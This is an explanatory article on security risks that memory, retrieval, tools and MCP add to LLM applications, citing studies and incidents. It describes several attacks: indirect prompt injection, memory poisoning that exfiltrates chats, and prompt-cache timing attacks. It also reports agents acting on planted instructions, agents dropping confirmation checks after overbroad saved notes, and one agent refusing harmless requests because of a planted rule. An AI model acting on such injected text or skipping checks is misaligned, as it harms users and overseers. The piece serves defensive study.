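# How Memory, Retrieval, Tools and MCP Raise the Risk of LLM Applications

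## What an LLM application is made of, and what a wrong answer can do by itself

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Most people use one through a product, such as a chatbot on a shop's website, a coding assistant or a helper in an email program. These products are called LLM applications, and each consists of a model and the software that feeds it text and acts on its output.

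The simplest LLM applications only display the model's output. Many developers now also let the software keep notes about users, search company documents, send emails or connect to other firms' systems. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) explain why this matters for security in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*. A model that only emits text may misinform someone, while the same model with access to files, email and databases can turn bad text into "external side effects". This section starts with an application that has none of these additions, to make clear what each one changes.

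### One request through a plain chatbot

A fictional company sells coffee machines and runs a support assistant on its website. In its basic form, the assistant has no access to orders, accounts or documents and can only answer questions. A customer asks whether they can return a machine after opening the box.

The software assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets for one response. Here the context consists of the system prompt (a page of the company's standing instructions on tone, delivery, warranty and the 30-day return rule), the conversation so far, and the new question. The model receives all this as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. The software then shows the answer in the chat window.

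None of this alters the model. If the customer asks a follow-up question, the software sends the whole conversation again. After the customer leaves, the next visitor's conversation starts with only the system prompt.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller path with eight stages, in which the software also looks up available tools, runs the ones the model selects and builds another context from the results. The coffee company's assistant needs only four of these stages: the customer asks a question, the software forwards it to the model, the model answers, and the software delivers the answer to the customer.

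### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Developers do label the text. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) sorts the message types of four common model interfaces into three levels of authority. System prompts and developer instructions rank highest, followed by user messages and then tool results. The level depends on where the text came from, so a structured tool result keeps the lowest rank even when an interface carries it inside a user message.

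This ranking is the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a training dataset from OpenAI, uses four ranks (system, developer, user, tool) and gives an exact rule for conflicts. The rule starts with every possible response and goes down the ranks from the top, keeping only the responses that also satisfy the instructions at each rank. If a rank's instructions would leave no response, the rule skips them. So when a system message forbids revealing a PIN and a user asks for it, the model should refuse. But the rule only settles conflicts, so a model applying it would still follow an instruction in a tool result if no higher-ranked instruction ruled it out.

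A bigger difficulty is that the labels are themselves tokens in the sequence. The model has learned to give them weight, but no separate mechanism enforces them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack. Programs use the language SQL to query databases, and attackers learned to type SQL commands into web forms, and careless websites ran them. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database can never run the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'". Prompt injection, in which someone gets a model to treat text they control as instructions, may therefore never have as complete a fix as SQL injection.

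A developer also could not sort sentences into instructions and information beforehand, because the same text can be either depending on context. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of a company whose system prompt prohibits sharing project details with outsiders. An email that arrives through a tool is plain information in one context, but in another the same email implies a directive to share the details, which conflicts with the company's rule.

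*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of what happens inside the model. The study placed identical passages of ordinary web text under each of five role labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same under every label, the classifiers could learn only the trace that the label leaves. The study then relabelled real user messages as tool output. Across four open models, the classifiers gave "user" an average probability of 76 to 88%, and "tool" never more than 20%. The models therefore represented text that sounded like a user's as user text, even though it was labelled as tool output.

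Ye and colleagues also tested whether this affected behaviour. They had an assistant with access to tools summarise web pages that each contained the same command to send a private file to an outsider. They framed the command in 212 different ways and ran 1,000 attempts. The command succeeded 2% of the time where it registered least as user text and 70% of the time where it registered most.

Training helps a good deal. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-5-Mini, on conflicts that an attacking model generated during training. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against people who adapted their attacks as they went rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Results for newer models are higher still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's automated tests,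 up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Gray Swan, a firm that specialises in such attacks, applied a harsher measure, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a given goal succeeds. This was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier model.

We can't tell from the scores alone whether models have become better at tracking who is speaking or better at recognising familiar attacks. Ye and colleagues suspect the latter for the models they examined, but they took their internal measurements on models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and newer models may not all work the same way. In either case, developers have to plan for a small share of attacks that work. OpenAI similarly said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025).

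### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types a message meant to override the instructions of the company that runs the application, perhaps by posing as a member of its staff. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish this from jailbreaking, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its safety policies, which is one possible aim of an injection. Other aims include leaking data and misusing tools.

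In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker who never talks to the application plants instructions in content that it will later put into the context, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, not noticing that one applicant has hidden a line of text in the file telling the model to approve them for interview.

Even an assistant that only displays text can do harm this way. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test that their security firm, Blue41, ran on the digital bank's assistant. The tester sent €0.02 to a customer's account and put instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, the bank's software added the description to the context as part of the transaction record, even though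 a stranger had written it. The assistant could then show the customer a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. This is the firm's own account of its work.

The coffee company's assistant is much less exposed to injection because its context holds only the company's instructions and the customer's own messages. A customer can try a direct injection and might get the assistant to print its system prompt or promise a free machine, but the answer goes to the customer who asked for it. An indirect injection could arrive only if a customer pasted in something another person had written, such as a suspicious email about an order.

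### Error and manipulation call for different controls

A bad answer can come from the model's own error or from an attacker manipulating the context. Models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, and a vague system prompt or an outdated return rule makes that more likely. The two kinds of bad answer can look identical on the screen, but Zhang and colleagues list misinformation and prompt injection separately among their fourteen threats.

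If the assistant gets one answer in a hundred wrong, about one answer in a hundred misleads somebody. These mistakes come up roughly as often as the questions that trigger them, so the company can find many of them by testing the assistant on the questions customers usually ask. Attackers, however, look for wording that works and try again when it fails. If an injection succeeds once in a hundred attempts, someone who can make a hundred independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan's count over 15 attempts is therefore a better measure of an attacker's chances than an average over single attempts.

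Better source text, accuracy tests, human review and improved models all reduce errors. In OpenAI's tests on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual mistakes, GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor. But an accurate model can still follow a planted instruction. To guard against manipulation, a developer needs to control which text reaches the model and what actions its output can trigger. Even perfect protection against attackers would not stop the coffee company's assistant from wrongly telling an honest customer that the return period is 60 days.

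### What one wrong answer cost Air Canada

A Canadian case shows what that last kind of mistake can lead to. On November 11, 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt searched Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, as long as they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought a ticket, later bought another for the journey home, and applied for the reduction well within the 90 days. Air Canada refused. The bereavement travel webpage that the chatbot had linked to in its answer ruled out claims after the trip.

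Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the dispute in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Nor did customers have to check one part of the site against another. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (The fares and charges itemised in the ruling in fact give damages of $670.88. Two of the totals are off by $10 each, both in the airline's favour.)

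The case often appears in discussions of AI liability, but the chatbot was almost certainly not an LLM. An Air Canada spokesperson said the company had developed it before generative AI became available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. The tribunal heard no evidence about how it worked, and *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, suggested it may have been a rule-based system with scripted replies. The ruling therefore doesn't show how often LLMs go wrong, and as a small-claims decision it left most questions about AI and liability open. It does show that a sentence on a screen can be enough to cause a loss, because a reader reasonably relied on one and spent money.

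An LLM could make the same mistake in a way that is harder to trace. It may give one customer the wrong return period and the next customer the right one, whereas a scripted error repeats until somebody edits the script.

### Four capabilities and four questions

Developers extend an assistant like this one in four main ways. With memory, the software saves notes from earlier conversations in a database, the memory store, and adds them to the context of later ones. The assistant can then start a conversation with a returning customer's machine model number already in its context, but a false note may also remain after the conversation that produced it. With retrieval, the software searches a document collection and adds the best matches to the context. The model can then answer from the current returns policy or a repair manual without developers having to fit both into the system prompt.

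A tool call is structured output from the model that the surrounding software carries out, such as sending an email or issuing a refund. An agent is an application that makes tool calls in a loop, choosing each step based on earlier results. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets LLM applications discover and call tools that other parties run. If a delivery company offered its parcel tracking through MCP, the coffee company could use it without building a special connection.

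Four questions bring out what each of these changes:

1. What new text can enter the context, and who can write it?
2. What data comes within reach of the model?
3. What can the output cause?
4. How long does the effect last?

Developers also need to ask these questions of the whole application, because private data, untrusted text and a way to send messages out are more dangerous together than apart.

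In the plain support assistant, only the company and the customer write the input, apart from whatever the customer pastes in. The model can reach only the system prompt and the customer's own conversation, so the company should keep passwords and other secrets out of the prompt. The output can only display text on one person's screen. That text drops out of the context when the conversation ends, but a customer who has read that the return period is 60 days may not act on it until day 45.

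## Memory kept between conversations: how one bad entry keeps working

The coffee company now gives its support assistant a memory store. The store keeps separate notes for each customer, so the dangers of sharing memory between users don't arise yet.

A wrong note saved in memory returns in later conversations, usually without any record of how it got there. In an assistant without memory, a wrong answer drops out of the context when the conversation ends.

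### The life of a note

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, divide the life of a memory into six phases. Five apply to any memory: writing, storing, recalling, using and deleting. The other is sharing between agents or users.

Many applications let the model decide what to save to memory and give it a tool for adding to a notes file. The model may turn a one-off request into a general rule, or record a stranger's text as a fact about the user. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) separates facts, which an agent reasons over, from preferences, which it applies as standing instructions. A mistaken preference therefore affects the agent's actions more directly than a mistaken fact.

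Software often shortens and merges stored notes, and details get lost. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's PDF with a payment procedure valid only until June 30. The agent saves the payment details without the end date, and on July 13 it sends an invoice payment to an obsolete account. A note can also lose its source. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark, AuthMemBench, in which summarising kept the content of a memory but erased the record of whether it was a user's fact, an observation or a standing instruction.

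If the software loads all its notes every time, a bad note reaches the model in every conversation. If it searches for notes that match the new question, the bad note reaches the model only when the topic fits. The note's position in the context also matters. Nanobot, an open-source personal assistant, copies its notes file into the system prompt, under a directive to "apply saved preferences automatically as standing instructions, no confirmation needed". A sentence from a web page can therefore enter the context one day as a tool result, at the bottom of the instruction hierarchy, and the next day as part of the system prompt, at the top.

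The model can also misuse a correct note. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) examines cases in which the current fact is in the context but the agent acts on an outdated version. Better search can't fix this, because the agent already has the current fact. Keeping an explicit record of the current state helped. Turning on one model's step-by-step reasoning didn't, and its score on 50 questions went from 84% to 76%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

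Deletion fails when the software removes a note but leaves summaries or other notes that drew on it.

Suppose a customer of the coffee company pastes a scam email containing a refund address into the chat and asks whether the email is genuine. The assistant correctly calls it suspicious, but the software saves the scammer's address in a note labelled "Refund contact for this customer." Six weeks later the customer asks how to get a refund, and the assistant gives them that address. The note contains no command that a filter could catch. According to the grading instructions in *SAFE-Mem* (2026), a study of memory defences, this is typical of poisoning, which usually plants a fact or a preference and relies on the agent to infer the behaviour later.

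### Rehberger's ChatGPT demonstration

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that this could happen in ChatGPT, which had gained a memory feature that February. He reported to OpenAI in May that a prompt injection could plant false memories, according to the timeline in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on his blog, Embrace The Red. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern.

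In June Rehberger sent a complete demonstration. An injection stored a memory in ChatGPT that made its macOS app keep sending the conversation to a server the attacker controlled, and the victim had to encounter the hostile content only once. The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) reported that the app sent both what the user typed and what ChatGPT replied, "including any future chat sessions".

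OpenAI released a fix in September 2024. Futurism reported that it stopped the app from sending the data out, but the fix left open whether hostile text could still create a memory. An application can block one harmful effect of a memory entry but keep the entry, which may then cause a different harm. In *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), for instance, an attacker planted an invented policy rule in an agent's memory, and the agent kept refusing harmless requests in later sessions.

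### Attacks that wait: Plant, Persist, Trigger

Rehberger's demonstration was a single case. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such attacks work. The researchers built 474 basic cases with simulated tools and ran four versions of each on seven models. In the baseline version, the hostile content had to take effect during the request in which the agent encountered it. In the other three, a later, harmless request triggered content that had remained in the session context (the history of the same conversation), in memory, or in skills, which are reusable written procedures that an agent saves for certain kinds of task.

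The study compared three kinds of attack. One planted an instruction that lay dormant until a later request. Another planted an instruction that needed details the attacker lacked, so that the agent had to get them from the user. The last planted false information for the agent to rely on. These are the average attack success rates over the seven models:

| What the attacker planted | Same request | Session context | Memory | Skills |
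|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Instruction to get details from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False information | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

False information worked best overall because the agent didn't have to do anything unusual. In one case, a user asked an agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop, and the agent deleted a different product because an attacker had put that product's number in its history. The attack that collects details looks stranger. When asked about coffee shops, one agent first asked for the names of a private code repository and a collaborator, gave the collaborator access, and then listed the coffee shops.

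A model's resistance to immediate attacks did not reliably predict its resistance to stored ones. GPT-5.4 followed 3.7% of hostile instructions when they were in the same request and 35.2% when they came from memory. Qwen3.5-Flash followed 3.7% in both cases. Li and colleagues used a separate attack template for each combination of attack and storage type, so some of the differences between combinations may come from the templates' wording. They also reproduced the attacks with working tools in OpenCode, an agent for programmers, where the attacks succeeded in about 40% of 150 test tasks on each of two models.

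An agent that saved hostile content without acting on it could still cause harm later. The study followed up on such runs with one more triggering request in a new session, without the attacker adding anything new. For dormant instructions in the memory of Qwen3.5-Plus, this raised the share of saved entries that had caused harm from 41.0% to 85.6%.

### What happens after the attacker leaves

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem over a longer period and measures planting separately from triggering. An attack on memory requires both steps, so its success rate is the share of attempts that plant an entry multiplied by the share of planted entries that are later triggered. The study ran 101 attack tasks on Nanobot with five models. In 35 tasks the attack had to work immediately, in 36 it used the notes file, and in 30 it used a list of scheduled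 tasks that the agent reads whenever a timer activates it.

After planting, they started five new sessions with a related question and no attacker. The results for the notes file were:

| Model | Entries planted, of 36 | Entries that later fired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 8 |
| GLM-5 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 | 19 |

The models differed mostly in how often they saved a bad entry to memory. Once it was saved, four of the five acted on it at least 79% of the time. GLM-5 acted on it less often because it checked the destination before sending data and asked the user to confirm unfamiliar addresses.

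The attacks showed no steady decline over the five sessions, which is unsurprising because the file stayed the same and the researchers repeated the same question each time. Real users change the subject, so Xu, Wang and colleagues treat their trigger rates for memory as an upper bound. Scheduled tasks, however, don't depend on what the user asks. Nanobot's timer goes off every 30 minutes by default, so a planted task has 48 chances a day to run.

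Stored attacks succeeded more often on average than immediate ones in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, but less often on all five models in *After the Attacker Leaves* (38.9% against 60.0% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example). The two studies used different attack texts and agents, so it remains unclear whether storage makes a single attempt more likely to work. Both found that one successful write can cause harm in later sessions. Neither tested models as recent as GPT-6 Astra, which resists ordinary injections better than its predecessor and may also save fewer malicious entries to memory.

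### Temporary preferences that become standing rules

Memory can go wrong in the same way even when everyone is honest. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with four models on 70 everyday conversations written for the study, each 24 turns long. The researchers checked what the assistant had written into its long-term files. Their Harm Score counts changes that weaken the need for confirmation, widen the use of tools or drop safety checks, and gives more weight to changes in the most influential files.

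Ordinary conversations scored nearly as high on this measure as conversations containing an attack. With GPT-5.4, the routine chats averaged 5.47, while versions with one added injection scored between 5.03 and 5.96, depending on the type. The score measures risky text in the files, not harmful actions.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested how models' saved notes affect their later actions. The researchers gave models minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it to stop asking, and the model wrote a note. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions" and ended it with "Just proceed." The researchers then loaded such notes into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, where asking the user or running a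 check would have revealed a problem.

Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the check in less than 1% of runs. With a note, Sonnet did so in 66 to 81% of runs and Opus in 35 to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. The notes came only from coding chores but had about as much effect on everyday tasks.

The problem comes partly from how the notes are written. A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. But when the researchers supplied the original conversation instead of a note, the two models still applied the user's permission too broadly and took unsafe actions in 10 to 60% of runs. Liang and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out the failure, so the rates don't predict how often it happens in normal use.

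An assistant that can only write text has the same weakness. In other tests, notes from users who had suffered from careless feedback made Opus 4.7 report flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from around 1%. Notes from users who had asked for kindness made several models miss more errors in the user's mathematics. At the coffee company, a customer in a hurry might ask for a short answer without the usual warnings. If the note reads "prefers answers without warnings" and the customer asks months later how to repair the machine, the assistant may leave out the instruction to unplug it.

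### Harmless notes that together reveal a secret

An agent can also disclose something that no entry in its memory contains. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to note the date of an appointment and, in another session, mentions the code for booking it. Later, a public directory shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. When the user asks for a packing list, the agent may mention the counselling, although the user never did.

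This matters most when the answer goes to somebody else. In one test case, the user wants a message to a letting office about changing a payment date. Together, the notes show that the user is on a repayment plan for overdue rent, and a draft could reveal that to the office.

The study's benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases like this. In each, the complete history reveals a sensitive fact that no single session does, and the final task doesn't require that fact. Yang and colleagues ran the cases through six memory systems, with the small model Qwen3.5-9B writing the answers. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date. This happened in 5.9 to 13.9% of cases, even though the model was instructed not to volunteer private facts. The figure was 22.9% with the full conversations in the context, so keeping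 selected notes led to fewer disclosures than keeping everything. However, some facts were disclosed with the memory systems but not with the full history. Other models of up to 31 billion parameters also disclosed some of the facts with every memory system. Yang and colleagues didn't test the largest models.

An application can't easily screen for this when it saves a note, because a date or a code is harmless until the other pieces arrive. Yang and colleagues tried several remedies on two of the memory systems, A-Mem and MemGPT:

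- A stronger privacy instruction barely helped A-Mem (13.9% to 13.2%) and roughly halved disclosure in MemGPT (11.1% to 5.9%).
- Masking personal details in the notes ended disclosure, but task completion fell from about 20% to 5% in A-Mem and from 18% to 7% in MemGPT.
- Recalling only one note at a time also ended it, with a smaller loss of task completion.
- Replacing the names and codes that connected the notes cut disclosure to 5.6% and 1.4%, though the model refused more requests.
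- A second model that checked each answer before release removed nearly all disclosures without reducing task completion overall.

The last remedy looks best, but the checking model received information about what each task permitted. A real application would have to determine that itself.

### Why deleting the bad entry is hard

After an attack or a mistake, someone has to find the bad entry and remove it without damaging the rest. *MemSecBench* tests removal separately from the attack. Chen and colleagues ran 310 cases on 24 configurations, combining two agents (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three models. In each case they checked whether the hostile content stayed in memory, whether it later caused a specified harm, whether the agent could remove it, and whether the good entries survived.

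On average, the hostile content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and caused harm in 50.3%. The 84.2% planting rate is much higher than most of those in *After the Attacker Leaves*, partly because some of the hostile content arrived as an ordinary user message, which a model has more reason to accept. The largest drop came after recall, when the model had the bad entry in its context but did not adopt it.

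For the repair test, the researchers gave the agent a neutral request that didn't identify the bad entry. Agents removed or neutralised the hostile content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but they preserved all the required good entries in only 62.5% and did both in 56.1%. Measuring only removal would have greatly overstated how well the repairs worked. At the coffee company, the scammer's address might sit in the same note as the customer's delivery address, so an agent that deleted the whole note would lose the delivery address too.

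No memory system was reliably good at repair. A-MEM succeeded in 88 to 93% of cases with OpenClaw and in 21 to 49% with Hermes. A developer therefore has to test the agent, memory system and model together.

Agents also need someone to ask them to check their stored files. In one experiment, Xu, Wang and colleagues told agents at the start of each session that they could inspect these files and correct anything suspicious, but the agents made no corrections or deletions over five sessions.

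The damage from a bad entry is even harder to repair once other entries have been derived from it. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which agents repeatedly turned past work into new skills. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. Software can remove derived entries this way only if it has recorded which entries they came from.

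### Controls and what they cost

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) attaches a record of origin, called provenance, to every memory entry. The record identifies the writer, carries a digital signature and lists the earlier entries that influenced the new one, with a weight for each. The signature proves who wrote an entry but can't prove that the content is safe. If an agent summarises a hostile web page, the signature on the summary is valid because the agent did write it.

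MemLineage handles this by following the links backwards. If an entry leads back to an outside source through links whose weights are all above a threshold, it counts as untrusted. The model may still read it, but the software refuses sensitive actions that depend on it. The threshold is difficult to choose because the source's influence fades with each rewriting. In one test schedule, the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% at every step, so the fifth link has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 would miss that link. A threshold of 0.1 would catch it, but would also mark as untrusted more entries that an outside source hardly affected.

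In a scripted test of three attack types, signatures alone stopped one and MemLineage stopped all three. The script fixed the behaviour of both the attacker and the agent, so the test shows that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't estimate real attack rates. Tests with live models were small. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the harmful action went ahead in 5 of 20 trials without protection and in none with MemLineage, though that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 16% with MemLineage. The record-keeping takes less than a millisecond per operation.

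Enforcement by software is important here. Xu, Wang and colleagues tried labelling the stored files as untrusted in the text that the model reads. This reduced the number of attacks that got planted, but in five of six comparisons it did not make a planted entry less likely to take effect. Provenance also has limits. Blocking actions wouldn't stop the coffee company's assistant from displaying the scammer's address, so the software would also have to show the customer where the address came from, or keep such notes out of answers about payments. Provenance also does little against an overbroad preference, because that preference really did come from the user.

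Checking content before saving it to memory can catch some bad entries earlier. Li and colleagues tested a monitor that examined incoming content and blocked unsafe updates to memory and skills. Across four models, it cut the average attack success rate from 31.8% to 16.4%. Xu, Du and colleagues had other models review changes to the long-term files after each conversation and undo the dangerous ones. This brought the Harm Score close to zero but undid many harmless changes, so the assistant would lose information the user wanted it to keep.

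The application could instead ask the user to approve each note. None of these experiments tested how well people review notes, and users who get a request after every conversation may start approving them without reading. It seems more sensible to ask only about notes that change permissions, payment details or contact addresses, and to show each note's exact wording and the situation it came from.

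Users should also be able to see and edit what the application has saved. After the ChatGPT demonstration, Rehberger urged users to keep reviewing their stored memories, SC Media reported. Reviewing them lets a customer spot a refund address they don't recognise. It works less well for preferences, since Liang and colleagues found that how broad a note looked did not consistently predict how much unsafe behaviour it caused.

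Expiry dates limit the damage from entries that nobody notices. A planted task that runs every 30 minutes could run 1,440 times in 30 days, and a one-day limit would reduce that to 48. The date has to come from the original source and stay with the note through every summary. Otherwise the supplier's payment procedure stays in memory past its deadline, or later updates keep renewing the hostile entry, as in one attack that Lin and colleagues describe. Deleting the least-used notes is no substitute, because it would keep a harmful entry that the software recalls often. Expiry also removes useful facts, so a coffee machine's model number should last as long as the customer owns the machine, while a request for short answers could end with the conversation.

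RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or permanently deleting (purging) memory once an application no longer needs it. Encryption protects notes from someone who steals the database, but a poisoned note does the same harm once the application decrypts it. A purge has to include summaries, search indexes and backups, because restoring an old backup can bring back an entry the user deleted.

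The coffee company could avoid much of this work by saving less. If the memory has only fixed fields for the machine's model and purchase date, and no free text, it can't hold a stranger's refund address or a rule about leaving out warnings. The customer would then have to explain in every conversation that the water in their area is hard and the machine has been in for repair twice.

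## How one user's data reaches another user

The coffee company's memory store keeps separate notes for each customer. But all the customers share the same servers, database and model, so their notes stay private only if every part of that system keeps each customer's notes separate.

One user's data can reach another user in three ways, and most of these leaks don't require an attacker. Ordinary software can deliver the data to the wrong person. An application that stores several people's notes together can show one person's note to another. An agent that finds someone else's login can use it while working for the current user.

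### The ChatGPT incident of March 2023

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the problem to redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to reach a cache. A cache is a fast temporary store, which here held user information so that the servers didn't have to query the main database for every request. The servers reached it through a pool of open connections that all users' requests shared, and each request took the next reply waiting on its connection. The fault worked like this:

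1. A server asks the cache for user A's data.
2. Something cancels the request after it has gone out but before the server has read the reply.
3. The connection returns to the pool with A's reply still waiting on it.
4. The server uses the same connection to ask for user B's data and reads the first reply in line, which is A's.
5. If the reply is not the type of data the server expected, B gets an error message. If the type happens to match, the server accepts A's data and shows it to B.

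Most mix-ups ended in an error. But at 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI had changed its server in a way that accidentally caused a surge in cancelled requests, which led to more mix-ups.

Besides conversation titles, some users may have seen the first message of another user's new conversation. The fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed that other people actually saw the details of far fewer subscribers. To see them, another subscriber had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the subscription page during those hours.

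OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch, searched its logs for affected users and improved its logging. It also added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. Before that, a reply of the right type could pass even if it belonged to another user. The check can also catch mix-ups with other causes.

The language model was not involved in this leak, so the same data would have leaked even if the model had resisted every prompt injection. Other shared infrastructure has had similar weaknesses. Asana, which makes work-management software, leaked data between customers through its MCP server, and there was a channel between the sandboxes in which ChatGPT runs code.

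### What a shared cache can reveal

Some caches can leak information even when they work correctly. A model has to process its whole context before it starts to answer. To save money and start answers sooner, providers can keep the intermediate results for the beginning of a context and reuse them when another request starts with exactly the same tokens. The coffee company's system prompt is the same in every conversation, so the provider can process it once and reuse the results thousands of times.

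That difference in speed can reveal what other people have written. Suppose a provider shares one cache among all its customers, and a law firm's requests begin with a standard form that names the client. A stranger who knows the form could send it with a guessed name and time the response. A response that started unusually quickly would suggest that somebody had recently sent the same text.

The stranger learns only whether each guess was probably right and never sees the firm's prompt. The attack works best when the secret is one of a few possible values in a known template. It is much less useful against long free text, because the guess has to match the prompt from the first token through the secret. Network delays also make the timing harder to measure accurately.

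A provider can prevent this between customers by giving each one a separate cache, which loses only the savings on text that customers have in common. But the coffee company's visitors would all still share its cache. In the plain version of the assistant, a visitor's first message comes straight after the system prompt, so one visitor could in principle test guesses about another's message. The company could stop this by putting a secret marker, different for each user, between the system prompt and the private text.

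Caching finished answers is riskier. Some applications reuse an old answer when a new question resembles an earlier one. This is fine for "What is the return period?", but if the cache doesn't separate users, a customer who asks "Where is my order?" may get another customer's delivery details.

### Notes that lose their owner

Suppose the coffee company now lets its assistant learn from all its customers. One customer discovers that straightening the water tank quiets a rattling pump, and the assistant saves the tip for the next person with a noisy machine. The memory store then contains notes from many people, and the software has to determine who may read each one.

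*Entity-Collision* (Deng, 2026) describes how one user's data could reach another in Engram, Deng's open-source memory system. In the paper's example, Alice writes that she is meeting Mallory at 3 p.m. at the Whitebridge, and Engram saves the message with Alice as its owner. A language model later turns saved messages into short facts, and Engram stores "Alice meets Mallory at the Whitebridge" as a new note without copying the owner. Engram used a blank owner to mark system notes that everybody may read, so Bob could get the fact about Alice's meeting when he searched for Mallory.

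The access check worked as Deng had designed it, but the note it checked no longer recorded its owner. A one-line change fixed this by giving each extracted fact the same owner as the original message. Deng found the fault before it exposed any outside user's data.

Other steps in Engram could reveal that a private note existed, or interfere with it, without showing its text:

- **Search:** Engram ranked everybody's notes first and removed the forbidden ones afterwards. If Bob's private notes filled the list of candidates, Alice could get no results even though she had matching notes.
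- **Removing duplicates:** When Bob saved something very similar to one of Alice's notes, Engram discarded it as a duplicate. Bob could work out from the missing note that somebody had already saved something like it.
- **Merging:** A background step hid the less important of two nearly identical notes, whoever owned them. One user's notes could therefore make another's disappear.

Deng fixed all three by accounting for ownership before these steps compared or ranked notes. The tests cover a single system, so we can't infer from them how common such faults are.

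An application can also record the right owner for a piece of data and then ignore that record. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, by Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), tests MemClaw, a commercial memory service that the researchers' own group built. MemClaw's tenants are separate customer organisations that use the same software, and each tenant's agents belong to groups called fleets. An agent with a low trust level should be able to read only its own fleet's notes, so a low-trust customer-support agent shouldn't be able to read billing notes meant for finance agents.

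In a test on May 30, 2026, a low-trust agent asked for another fleet's note by its ID and received it. The service had correctly identified the agent, but the code that fetched notes by ID checked only the tenant. The next day, the operator fixed the flaw by adding a filter that the search function already had. In a retest, all 36 forbidden reads failed, and all 36 permitted reads across fleets and all 12 within a fleet succeeded. The service now answers a forbidden request with "not found", so the agent can't tell whether the note exists.

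In 72 of 164 tests, a search limited to one fleet returned a note it should have left out, though the researchers ran these searches with a key that covered the whole tenant. All the tests took place inside one tenant, so they don't show whether one organisation could reach another's notes.

### A correct note that is wrong for someone else

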